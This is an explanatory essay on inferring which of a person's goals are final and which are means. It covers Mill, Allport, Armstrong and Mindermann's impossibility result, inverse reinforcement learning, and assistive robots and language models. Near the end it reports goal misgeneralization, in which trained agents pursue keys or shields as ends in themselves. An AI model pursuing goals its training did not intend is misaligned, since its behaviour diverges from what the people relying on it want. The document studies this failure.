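According to Bostrom, people usually seek far more resources than they need to live on, and much of this is for status, friends and influence. A large fortune can therefore be a means to being admired, so its size doesn't show that the owner wants money for its own sake. Spending it on something the neighbours can see, such as a sports car, suggests a wish for admiration more than keeping it in a secret bank account does, but doesn't prove it.

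Failing to stop seeking resources is also weaker evidence of a final goal than it looks. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. If it gives up nothing to get more resources, it has no reason to stop. Similarly, a millionaire whose investments keep growing untouched may not care about the growth. The observer learns more when someone has to give something up to continue, such as an evening with friends.

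What people refuse to do for money is also informative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it values the welfare of people elsewhere at least a little. Likewise, someone who wants money but turns down a well-paid job at a tobacco company probably cares about something else too, though the refusal doesn't show what they want the money for.

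### When the means becomes an end

The third column of the table describes a real possibility. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, apart from what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself. They can want to have it more than they want to use it, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their desires for what it buys fade. Mill thought money had by then become part of their happiness.

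Mill gave the same account of virtue. People first value virtue because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and some then come to love it for its own sake. Mill welcomed this, because a love of virtue benefits other people, while a love of money often harms them. So when someone comes to value a means as an end, it isn't necessarily a mistake that an observer should explain away.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) called this "functional autonomy," meaning that a motive can outlast the need it first served. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and later became a wealthy banker, but still longs for the sea. Allport later distinguished routines that merely persist from interests and values that have become part of who someone is. The routines are closer to the commuter's habit of driving to her old office, and only the interests and values clearly involve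 a new final goal.

People sometimes expect their final goals to change. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not like children when they make the decision.

Experiments show that people can pursue a means even when it doesn't get them more of what they want. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered people a short task that earned vanilla ice cream or a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most chose the short task. When the tasks earned points that bought the same ice creams, and the longer task earned more points, many more people chose the longer task. In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and others let people earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who could earn them quickly earned far more than they ate, although they couldn't take the rest home.

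These results don't show that anyone valued points or chocolates for their own sake. "More is better" is usually a good rule, and people may have followed it without thinking about what they would do with the extra. In *Money as Tool, Money as Drug*, Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006) argued more broadly that money's usefulness can't fully explain how strongly people want it. Their argument supports Mill's claim that some people want money beyond its use, but it doesn't show which people do.

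A small machine shows how hard such a change is to spot. Thorstad describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys, but also acquired a goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. While it still needed each key for a chest, collecting keys looked like good planning. (Thorstad doubts that more capable systems, with much broader training, would make this mistake.)

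The same is true of a saver who has come to love money. Suppose she and a prudent saver would each save in 95% of months during their working lives. After forty years of monthly observations, an observer has learned nothing about which kind of saver she is. At 85, she has more money than she could ever spend and nobody to leave it to. She could move to a warm flat near her friends for a tenth of her savings. If a prudent saver would refuse 10% of the time and a lover of money 80%, her refusal multiplies the odds that she loves money by 8.

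The figures are illustrative, and the refusal has other explanations. She may expect to live to 105, plan to leave everything to charity, or be thrifty out of habit. Even if she loves money for its own sake, we can't tell from her refusal whether she has done so since her first pay packet or only since she ran out of things to save for.

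## Whether behaviour alone can fix which goals are final

A lawyer stays at her desk until ten most nights. She may love the work, or she may dislike it but want a promotion. She may also want to be home by six but misjudge every morning how long the day's work will take. Working late is a final goal in the first case and an instrumental step in the second, but it is neither in the third because she never meant to stay.

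Whether her behaviour could show which of these is true depends on how much of it an observer sees and what else the observer knows. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The behaviour an observer happens to see shows which of her goals are final.
- Her behaviour in every possible situation would show it to an observer who knew her planner, the process that turns her goals and beliefs into actions.
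- Her behaviour in every possible situation would show it even to an observer who didn't know her planner.

A few ordinary weeks of behaviour aren't enough to show which goals are final, because she stays late in all three cases. But her full range of behaviour comes close if the observer knows how she plans. Suppose she plans well apart from random slips. If the firm promises her the promotion whatever hours she works, and she starts going home at six, she was staying for the promotion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, draw on earlier proofs that unlimited behaviour in one environment, interpreted with the right model of a noisy planner, yields a reward function that correctly ranks every way of acting in that environment. Changing the environment then separates most final goals from subgoals. Her behaviour still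 can't settle whether her reward function includes shaping, but shaping never gives her a reason to act differently.

Without knowledge of the planner, the position is much worse.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and so would learn nothing by watching for longer. The observer must split the policy $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. A planner is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and a pair fits if $p(R)=\pi$.

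Their first result is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. For example, the lawyer might want above all to be a lighthouse keeper, but have a planner that makes her work late at the office whatever she wants.

That planner is implausible, but more ordinary ones cause the same problem. The table adds a fourth lawyer, who wanted only the promotion but is slow to reconsider her routines.

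| What happens | Loves the work | Wants promotion, plans well | Wants to be home, misjudges tasks | Wants promotion, slow to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | Stays late | Stays late | Stays late | Stays late |
| The firm has just promoted her | Stays late | Goes home | Stays late | Stays late |
| A colleague gives her accurate estimates of each task | Stays late | Stays late | Takes on less and goes home | Stays late |

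The first and last columns match, although work is an end for one lawyer and a means for the other. More tests, such as watching both lawyers for another two years, could separate them. But whatever the result, a wish for promotion, combined with an even slower planner, would produce the behaviour that love of the work predicts.

An observer can weigh planners by how common they seem. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is then an average over planners:

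$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

Suppose the lawyer is still working late a month after her promotion. The chance of this is 95% if she loves the work. If she wanted only the promotion, the chance is 5% if she reconsiders promptly and 95% if she doesn't. For an observer who thinks 10% of people are slow to reconsider, the late nights favour love of the work by about 7 to 1. For an observer who thinks 90% are slow, they favour it by only 1.1 to 1. Watching other people won't show which observer is right, because their behaviour is open to the same two readings.

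### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists meet a similar problem whenever many laws fit the same measurements, and they usually prefer the simplest. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this remedy fails here. They measure the complexity $K$ of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

1. A program for any fitting pair also gives the policy, with one short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
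2. A short instruction is also enough to build certain absurd pairs from the policy, so these are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable contains a lot of information that the policy lacks, so it is more complex.

For some small constants $c$ and $c'$, the first three steps amount to

$$K(\text{absurd pair})\;\le\;K(\pi)+c\;\le\;K(\text{any fitting pair})+c'.$$

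There are three absurd pairs, and they give wildly different accounts of what the lawyer wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What the lawyer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes whichever action pays most at once | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does, for its own sake |
| Takes whichever action pays least at once | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | To avoid everything she does |

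In the corridor, leaving the chest open refuted the idea that the agent liked each step for its own sake. It wouldn't refute the version in the second row, because that reward function gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in every situation, including the one with the open chest.

The fourth step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would contain many numbers. For example, irrelevant digits can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so any split depends partly on who makes it. Nobody has found a simple rule for making the split, despite a long search. This evidence supports the conjecture, but a short rule might still exist.

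Even then, the reasonable pair would only tie with the absurd ones and with its own reverse. If the lawyer wants the promotion and plans well, someone who dreads it and plans as badly as possible would act identically. Describing that person takes only two extra minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planning.

The argument assumes a programming language in which the instructions for building these pairs are short. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the reasonable pair, but they would need to know the reasonable pair first.

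### Considering only human biases

Psychologists know a good deal about how people go wrong, so an observer could consider only planners that make those mistakes, rather than every mathematical function. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried this with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay $d$ counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

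In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. With the maze model that allows one possible stop, we would look for a place on Beth's route that she wanted to visit, whereas with Evans and colleagues' model we can explain the route by a place she wanted to avoid.

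In another case, an agent ate at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took Beth's route to the café on the other. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, but a model that includes temptation gave a 59% probability that it prefers the café. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% also chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. Better evidence comes from 120 people who had seen the agent go efficiently to the café on earlier trips. They rated temptation the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's.

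This reply can work, but it means behaviour alone is not enough, because the observer also relies on the list of biases. That list has to include the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and so mistake a means for an end.

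Restricting the planner works best when decisions are simple. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. An observer can work out exactly how such a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even if the person's decisions are imperfect.

A known bias can even help an observer infer what an agent prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so the observer can't infer its preference from its route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the agent is an optimist, or they may conclude that it likes danger.

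### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. They simulated agents in small mazes, some perfect and others short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random errors. They gave each learner 8,000 of these agents' policies, then calculated how much of the available reward a machine would get by acting on what the learner inferred.

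| What the learner relied on | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| An assumption that agents plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| An assumption that agents follow the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| A planner learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| A planner learned from a near-perfect starting point | 86.4% |
| A planner learned with no such starting point | 2.6% |

We should expect the result in the last row, given Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without known rewards or an assumption that agents plan fairly well, the learner had no basis for choosing the true reward over its opposite.

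The better results depend on information that would be hard to get for people. To learn the lawyer's planner from tasks with known rewards, an observer would need thousands of cases in which someone had already established what people like her wanted. Starting from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly is more practical, but the learner does not derive that assumption from their behaviour. The agents were also all simulated, and each used the same planner in every maze, whereas a person may plan carefully at work and badly at home.

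### Evidence from speech and the brain

If the lawyer explains why she stays late, her explanation is also behaviour, and her complete policy already includes every answer she would give. Her answer helps only an observer who assumes that people generally know what they want and are willing to say so. That assumption is usually sensible, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's judgments of their own values.

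Two people could act alike and still reach their decisions through different brain processes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has an almost unbeatable hand, but Bob is betting as though his is better, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

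If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would get around the impossibility result, which concerns only what can be inferred from a policy. But the engineer would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

### Agreement between observers

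People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, in addition to a preference for simplicity, people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

Observers can agree closely about goals and still make a fair number of mistakes. In Ying, Huang and colleagues' *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched animations of two shapes moving around and pushing objects. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average judgments of the shapes' goals correlated at 0.92. But the participants identified the goals that a program had given the shapes only 78% of the time. The lawyer's goals weren't set by a program, so observers' judgments of them can't be checked in this way.

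It is still reasonable to trust the shared assumptions, because observers are people too, so a planner like their own is a good first guess about someone else's. This guess is weaker across cultures, since a 1984 study cited by Armstrong and Mindermann found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### How much harm a slightly wrong planner does

No observer will have a perfect model of the lawyer's planner. Suppose her promotion is three years away and will be worth 100 to her when it comes, while the burden of the late nights is 40 in today's terms. If she discounts the promotion by a tenth for each year she has to wait, it is worth 73 to her now, enough to explain the late nights. An observer who thinks she discounts it by half each year will value it at only 12.5, and must suppose she gets at least 27.5 from the work itself. Overestimating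 people's impatience therefore makes their subgoals look like final goals.

Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor, or about how actions change the world, can in the worst case produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless by comparison, because it affects only the scale of the rewards.

In the corridor, a tiny error in the discount factor the observer assumes can matter. The observer can't rule out a reward function that gives the agent a bonus for taking the key and later cancels it with a penalty. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true one is 0.94, the bonus and penalty don't quite cancel for the agent. A bonus of about 4 leaves the agent a surplus of about 0.1, but a bonus of about 1,000 leaves a surplus of about 28, which is more than the reward of 10 for opening the chest.

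No sensible observer would propose a reward of 1,000 for a key. Skalse and Abate accept that some of their results might not apply to a narrower range of rewards that still includes the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct small errors in the model of the person that ruin the inference, but only by making the person behave oddly at exactly the moments the observer sees. They rule out such cases with a condition on how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. In their experiments, some of which used demonstrations by real people, small modelling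 errors also did little damage.

However, their proof assumes that a single reward function fits the behaviour best, which sets aside the ambiguity between means and ends. The proof gives good reason to think that better psychology will improve estimates of how much people want things, but much less reason to think that it will show which things they want for their own sake.

### Costs the observer hasn't thought of

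An observer can also be wrong about an action's drawbacks or what else the person could have done. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* gives an everyday example of a reason for avoiding a route that an observer can miss. In a crowded conference hall, the shortest way to the water may involve walking too close to other people, so someone takes a longer route. An observer who considers only physical effort sees no reason for the detour and may infer that the person wanted something along the way. Repetition makes the mistake worse, as it did with habit and ritual, because someone who dislikes squeezing past strangers will avoid it every time.

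The study tested whether people take social costs into account. Across six experiments, 1,554 adults in the United States read stories in which, for example, two people at a food truck could walk away, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or bite from the same one. The model gives each action a social cost:

$$\text{discomfort}=\text{risk}\times(1-I)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $I$ runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. A couple feels very little discomfort biting from the same burrito, but colleagues have to want the food enough to overcome their embarrassment. Participants also treated sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was more formal. In the experiments on food and desire, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average changes in participants' judgments.

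A version of the model without discomfort still did fairly well when participants judged only how much the pair wanted the food. Adding discomfort improved its predictions by 0.08 units of log-likelihood per participant, compared with 4.48 when they judged the relationship. So an observer who has never thought of social discomfort may still be roughly right about desires in many situations. The conference hall is a harder case because social discomfort is the only reason for the detour, but the experiments didn't test routes like that one.

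The model could account for discomfort only because the researchers had included it. An observer who ignores discomfort draws much the same conclusions when colleagues bite from the same burrito as when a couple does. That observer is likely to underestimate how much the colleagues wanted the food or how hard it was to get a knife.

### Is there a fact about which goals are final?

On one philosophical view, to want something is to be disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. If so, there is a fact about whether the lawyer would stay late after a promotion, even if nobody ever promotes her. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows all such facts and still can't separate her planner from her reward.

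Someone who holds this view could reply that some planners are incompatible with wanting. If a person reliably does what she thinks will bring a promotion, she can't be someone who dreads the promotion and plans terribly, because that isn't what "dread" means. This reply plausibly rules out the reversed pair, but it doesn't help with the lawyer who is slow to reconsider, since people can want something and keep pursuing it after it has stopped serving its purpose.

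A realist might instead look for the difference inside the lawyer's head. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. He argued that the machine would have no intelligence, however good its replies, because of how it produced them. Similarly, two lawyers might both decide to stay, with the thought of promotion playing a part in only one of the decisions. The arrows in the coffee robot's diagram represent this kind of fact. It is an open question whether people's goals are organised so neatly. A brain that mixes plans, habits and cached values might not represent final goals separately.

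Dennett holds that an observer is right to say the lawyer wants a promotion if treating her as a rational agent who wants one reliably predicts what she does. This description will be wrong about some evenings, but it is still useful because it is short and correctly predicts what she does on thousands of others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only pairs that reproduce every action, so their argument about complexity doesn't apply directly to rough descriptions like this.

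Preferring the shorter explanation still doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which is about as short and predicts just as well. Dennett's strategy rules it out by presuming that people are rational, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations might work equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. "She loves the work" and "she wants a promotion" could be two such interpretations, at least until a situation arises in which they predict different behaviour.

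The philosopher John Dewey questioned the idea that ends stay fixed while people look for means to them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people judge an end partly by what it takes to reach it, and revise it as they learn more. An end they have reached also becomes a means to whatever they do next. The lawyer may start staying late for a promotion, discover that she likes one kind of case, and then want a different promotion that would give her more cases of that kind.

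The distinction may still be determinate in some cases. In her first month, she may have cared only about the promotion, and an observer who said so would have been right. But by her third year, she may not have decided what she would do if the promotion no longer depended on her hours. If a friend asks, she may decide while answering. Her answer could then be a reliable guide to what she does next, even though it wasn't true of her before the question.

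## What goes wrong when a machine takes a person's means for an end

A machine that helps the lawyer may have to act before she has decided what she wants. If it takes a means for an end and wrongly concludes that she loves working late, it may bring her more work every evening. It could also make the opposite mistake of taking an end for a means, such as by concluding that she stays only for the promotion and passing the cases she enjoys to somebody else.

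### Supplying more of the step

Suppose a nurse studies flashcards for an hour every evening for 99 days and takes a licensing exam on the hundredth. A study app that infers she likes flashcards for their own sake will keep offering them after she has passed, like the rabbit that kept opening the bear's usual box after the toy had moved. It will also offer too many before the exam. If 100 hours of study give her a 90% chance of passing and another 100 would raise it only to 93%, she has good reason to stop at 100, but an app that treats every hour of flashcards as valuable in itself will keep offering more.

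The example adapts one from Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 discussion of what happens when inverse reinforcement learning relies on a wrong model of the person. In their version, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that understands the goal could predict all of them, but if small mistakes about the plan make it get two days wrong, it scores 98%. Anyone choosing between the learners by accuracy will pick the wrong one. The mistake becomes apparent only when a shortcut to the goal opens and the chosen learner predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

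One reply is that how people work shows what the work is for. The nurse spends longer on topics the exam covers, and a machine that takes the exam into account can predict this. Steinhardt and Evans find this reply reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that programs treating text as a string of words had predicted the next word better than programs built on theories of grammar, even though text does have grammar.

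The available data make the problem worse. Web services have short snapshots of many people, and their longer records cover only what people do online. The nurse's flashcards would be in such a record, but the exam and the job it led to probably wouldn't. So the behaviour that is easiest to collect includes many means, often without the ends they served.

A learner can also make this error by assuming that people know more than they do. If someone walks to a café that has already closed and then walks home, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk.

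Better prediction won't fix every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment were certain to work. A learner that models Bob as valuing smoking will predict his behaviour well in many situations, and may offer him cigarettes. Bob's behaviour alone can't show that this is a mistake, as with the lawyer who is slow to reconsider.

Machines can also come to pursue a former means as an end without observing anyone, like the key-collecting agent that Thorstad describes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests. They use the term goal misgeneralization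 when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal that its training didn't reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that kept collecting shields when there were no monsters left, and found that longer training episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that the training mazes matter because an agent that values keys for themselves acts much like one that doesn't when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Language models can show a weaker tendency of the same kind. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids containing a key but no door. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75%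 of its wasted moves went towards the key, though the key may have distracted the model rather than become its goal.

### Taking away what people enjoy

Many models of helping treat every step a person takes as a burden, which builds in the opposite error of taking an end for a means. Suppose a woman makes dinner in six steps, and the meal is worth 10 units to her. If each step takes 1 unit of effort but gives her 1.5 units of pleasure, she is better off cooking than being served.

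| | She cooks | A robot cooks for her | Effect of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking is a chore | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| She enjoys cooking | 13 | 10 | −3 |

A robot that has information only about the effort will calculate a gain of 6 in both cases. The woman who enjoys walking to the office would have the same problem with a machine that kept booking her a car.

The robot's error may be harder to notice than the app's. If the nurse ignores the flashcards that keep arriving, that is evidence against the app's conclusion. But once the robot has made dinner, the woman has nothing left to cook, so the robot never sees her choose to cook when she doesn't have to. She can complain, but she may not want to seem ungrateful, or may take a while to realise what she misses.

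Language models can make a similar mistake in conversation. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives the example of someone who shows a model their first finished creative project. By default, the model offers improvements, as if the project were only a step towards a better one. The paper finds that models often represent what the person was trying to achieve by sending the message, even when their replies don't reflect it.

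### Helpers that look past the step

Nakahashi and colleagues tested whether inferring subgoals makes a helper more useful. They simulated a second worker in their warehouse as the helper. It first learns from earlier trips which lists of items go to which destination, then watches a new trip begin. Once it is confident enough that a particular item is on the list, it announces that it will fetch that item, and the first worker replans without that item. If the helper can't decide, it does nothing. The first worker earns 100 points for finishing and loses 2 for every step.

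The researchers ran this for every combination of items in three types of job. A helper using their full model generally scored higher than helpers using the simpler models, and after seeing a few trips it did almost as well as a helper that knew the lists. The simpler models' results also depended much more on which trips the helper had seen. This makes sense because a helper that copies everything on a worker's path will fetch things the worker merely walked past.

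The simulation therefore shows the value of telling a subgoal from something incidental. It couldn't show the harm of removing something a worker enjoys, because the score treats all walking as undesirable. The simulated workers always took the best route for their list, so their goals were easier to infer than real people's.

People can tell a helper what to do, but they often ask for a means. Someone who wants a gem behind a locked door will ask for the key. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, treat such a request as a fragment of a plan for both the person and the helper. If $g$ is the goal, $\pi$ the joint plan, $a_t$ the person's action at time $t$ and $u_t$ anything the person says then, the helper's beliefs follow

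$$P(g,\pi\mid a,u)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(\pi\mid g)\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi).$$

The softmax rule gives the probability of the action, and a language model estimates the probability of the words. The helper leaves its own actions out of the product. Otherwise, it might infer from having stood still so far that the person's goal needs no help.

In one test problem, a person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. The method infers that the person wants the gem and fetches both keys, while a helper that takes the request literally brings only one. The researchers compared several methods on 30 problems with keys and gems and 25 household problems, such as setting a table, and reported the time taken relative to the method that uses both actions and words.

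| What the helper uses | Probability given to the true goal: gems | Time taken: gems | Probability given to the true goal: household | Time taken: household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| The literal request | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |

The last row roughly shows how much worse a machine does when it treats a requested means as the whole goal. The measure is rough because some requests were also ambiguous, such as a request for a red key when there were three. In the gem problems, the method's inferences about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 participants.

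The helper makes good use of the difference between means and ends here, but the researchers supplied that difference by allowing only gems as goals, as in the earlier maze with keys and gems.

### What uncertainty protects against

A helper that isn't sure of the goal can still look for an action that is useful either way. In another of the gem problems, someone asks the helper to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so the helper opens that one. It chooses the action with the best expected result across all the goals it considers possible, rather than planning only for the most likely one.

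Sometimes the robot has no action that is good both if the woman finds cooking a chore and if she enjoys it. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that cooking is a chore for her and a 30% chance that she enjoys it. Cooking for her would gain 6 in the first case and lose 3 in the second, an average gain of 3.3. If interrupting her to ask loses 0.5, asking first gains 3.7 on average, because the robot will then cook only if she wants it to. So it should ask. But if it is 90% sure that cooking is a chore, it is no longer uncertain enough to ask. Going ahead gains 5.1 on average and asking gains 4.9, so it will cook without checking whether she enjoys it.

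*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that works partly in this way. The robot measures its uncertainty about the person's goal by the entropy $H=-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, which is zero when the robot is certain, and asks a question when $H$ exceeds the penalty set for interrupting. In 967 simulated sessions where the robot had no list of recipes, it made 4.9 mistakes per session without questions. With about two questions per session it made 4.1, or 3.1 with a larger language model. The other methods made between 11 and 14.

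But the robot asked which dish the person was making. The researchers assumed that either partner could do any of the preparation, so a person who wanted to chop the vegetables herself would have counted as having the same goal as one who didn't.

Uncertainty about a person's goal doesn't protect a machine from error when the true goal isn't among those it considers. Suppose a retired man walks to the bakery every morning because he likes talking to the baker. A household robot considers only two explanations, that he wants bread and that he wants exercise. It expects him to go to the bakery on 90% of mornings if he wants bread and on 60% if he wants exercise, since he could walk elsewhere. If the robot starts from even odds, thirty visits in a row raise the odds that he wants bread to about 190,000 to 1. It then orders bread to the house without asking him, because it is already almost certain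 that bread is what he wants.

Adding "something else" to the robot's list may not help. The robot must still estimate how likely a visit would be if "something else" were true. Suppose it uses 50%, and starts by giving "something else" a 10% chance and each of the other two possibilities 45%. After thirty visits, the odds of bread against something else are about 200 million to 1, because each visit raises the probability of a definite explanation that predicts it relative to a vague one. A fixed rule, such as always asking before taking over something a person does every day, would protect him better because it doesn't depend on the robot having doubts.

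A learner can also go wrong by failing to consider a way that someone might plan. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. The learner assumed that she plans well apart from random errors, and after six days it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of this. When Alice finally did the task, the first learner attributed the whole episode to random error and returned to roughly its original estimate of how much she cared.

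### Language models as observers

Language models could help by suggesting goals that a programmer didn't list. Researchers have also combined them with inverse planning in other ways. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate a written description of a game into code, then used inverse planning to infer which trophy a player wanted. The results correlated with people's judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 answering directly. In one problem, Alice walked past the silver trophy towards the bronze one, and GPT-4 still favoured silver. In *AutoToM* (2025), the language model instead estimates how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief.

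More recent models are better at inferring goals directly from actions, but the improvement is uneven. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models lists of possible goals and some of an agent's actions. GPT-5.4's answer included the true goal 47% of the time when it saw a tenth of the actions and 79% when it saw them all. The older GPT-4o scored 44% with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them, and did worse in between. A conventional method rose from 45% to 99% by using means as evidence for ends: it counted how many of the steps required for each goal the agent had already taken. Because each problem listed the candidate goals, neither the models nor the conventional method had to decide whether a step was itself a goal.

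Naming a preference is harder without a list to choose from. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly named about 63% of people's unstated preferences between options and 52% of those about the order of steps. After demonstrations in which someone washed fruit before cutting it, the model often cut the fruit without washing it, skipping a step that mattered whatever the reason for it.

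*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) is the closest test of whether language models can separate a person's goals from the other outcomes of a plan. A plan usually has many outcomes, and the person may have wanted only some of them. A delivery plan, for instance, leaves a parcel at an address and a truck parked outside. The researchers gave each model a person's plan and some of the person's goals, and asked for the full set of goals. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, generally the best of the models, with the more successful of two prompts.

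| Type of problem | Hidden goals found | All goals right, with no extras | Answers with extra goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 44% | 19% | 25% |
| Making snacks | 52% | 24% | 12% |
| Deliveries | 82% of all goals, 66% of hidden ones | 39% | 7% |
| Rovers | 75% | 52% | 5% |
| Satellites | 55% | 12% | 5% |

None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told it to. Asking questions helped in some cases. Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on the blocks problems rose from 13% to 42%. But Qwen3.5-27B included extra goals in 36% of its answers on average, up from 11%. Another language model played the person and answered the questions. It sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information, such as that holding one block makes it easier to move others.

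These scores may understate what the models can do. The researchers altered the problems at random, and two different sets of goals can lead to the same plan, so even a perfect observer might get some of them wrong. The test also counts anything the person wants at the end of the plan as a goal. It can detect when a model mistakes a leftover truck for something wanted, but it doesn't measure whether the person wants the parcel delivered for its own sake.

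### Robots that separate a request from its steps

Roboticists often store what a person asked for separately from the steps that fulfil it. For *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 people making 1,836 requests in a household setting while an operator controlled a robot to carry them out. Annotators labelled each request with an overall intent and divided the robot's work into a total of 6,416 subtasks. Given only the words of a request, the model Gemma-4-31B predicted the right sequence of moving and handling steps 30% of the time. With video from both the person's and the robot's point of view, it was right 72% of the time, and 78% when it was also given where the person was looking.

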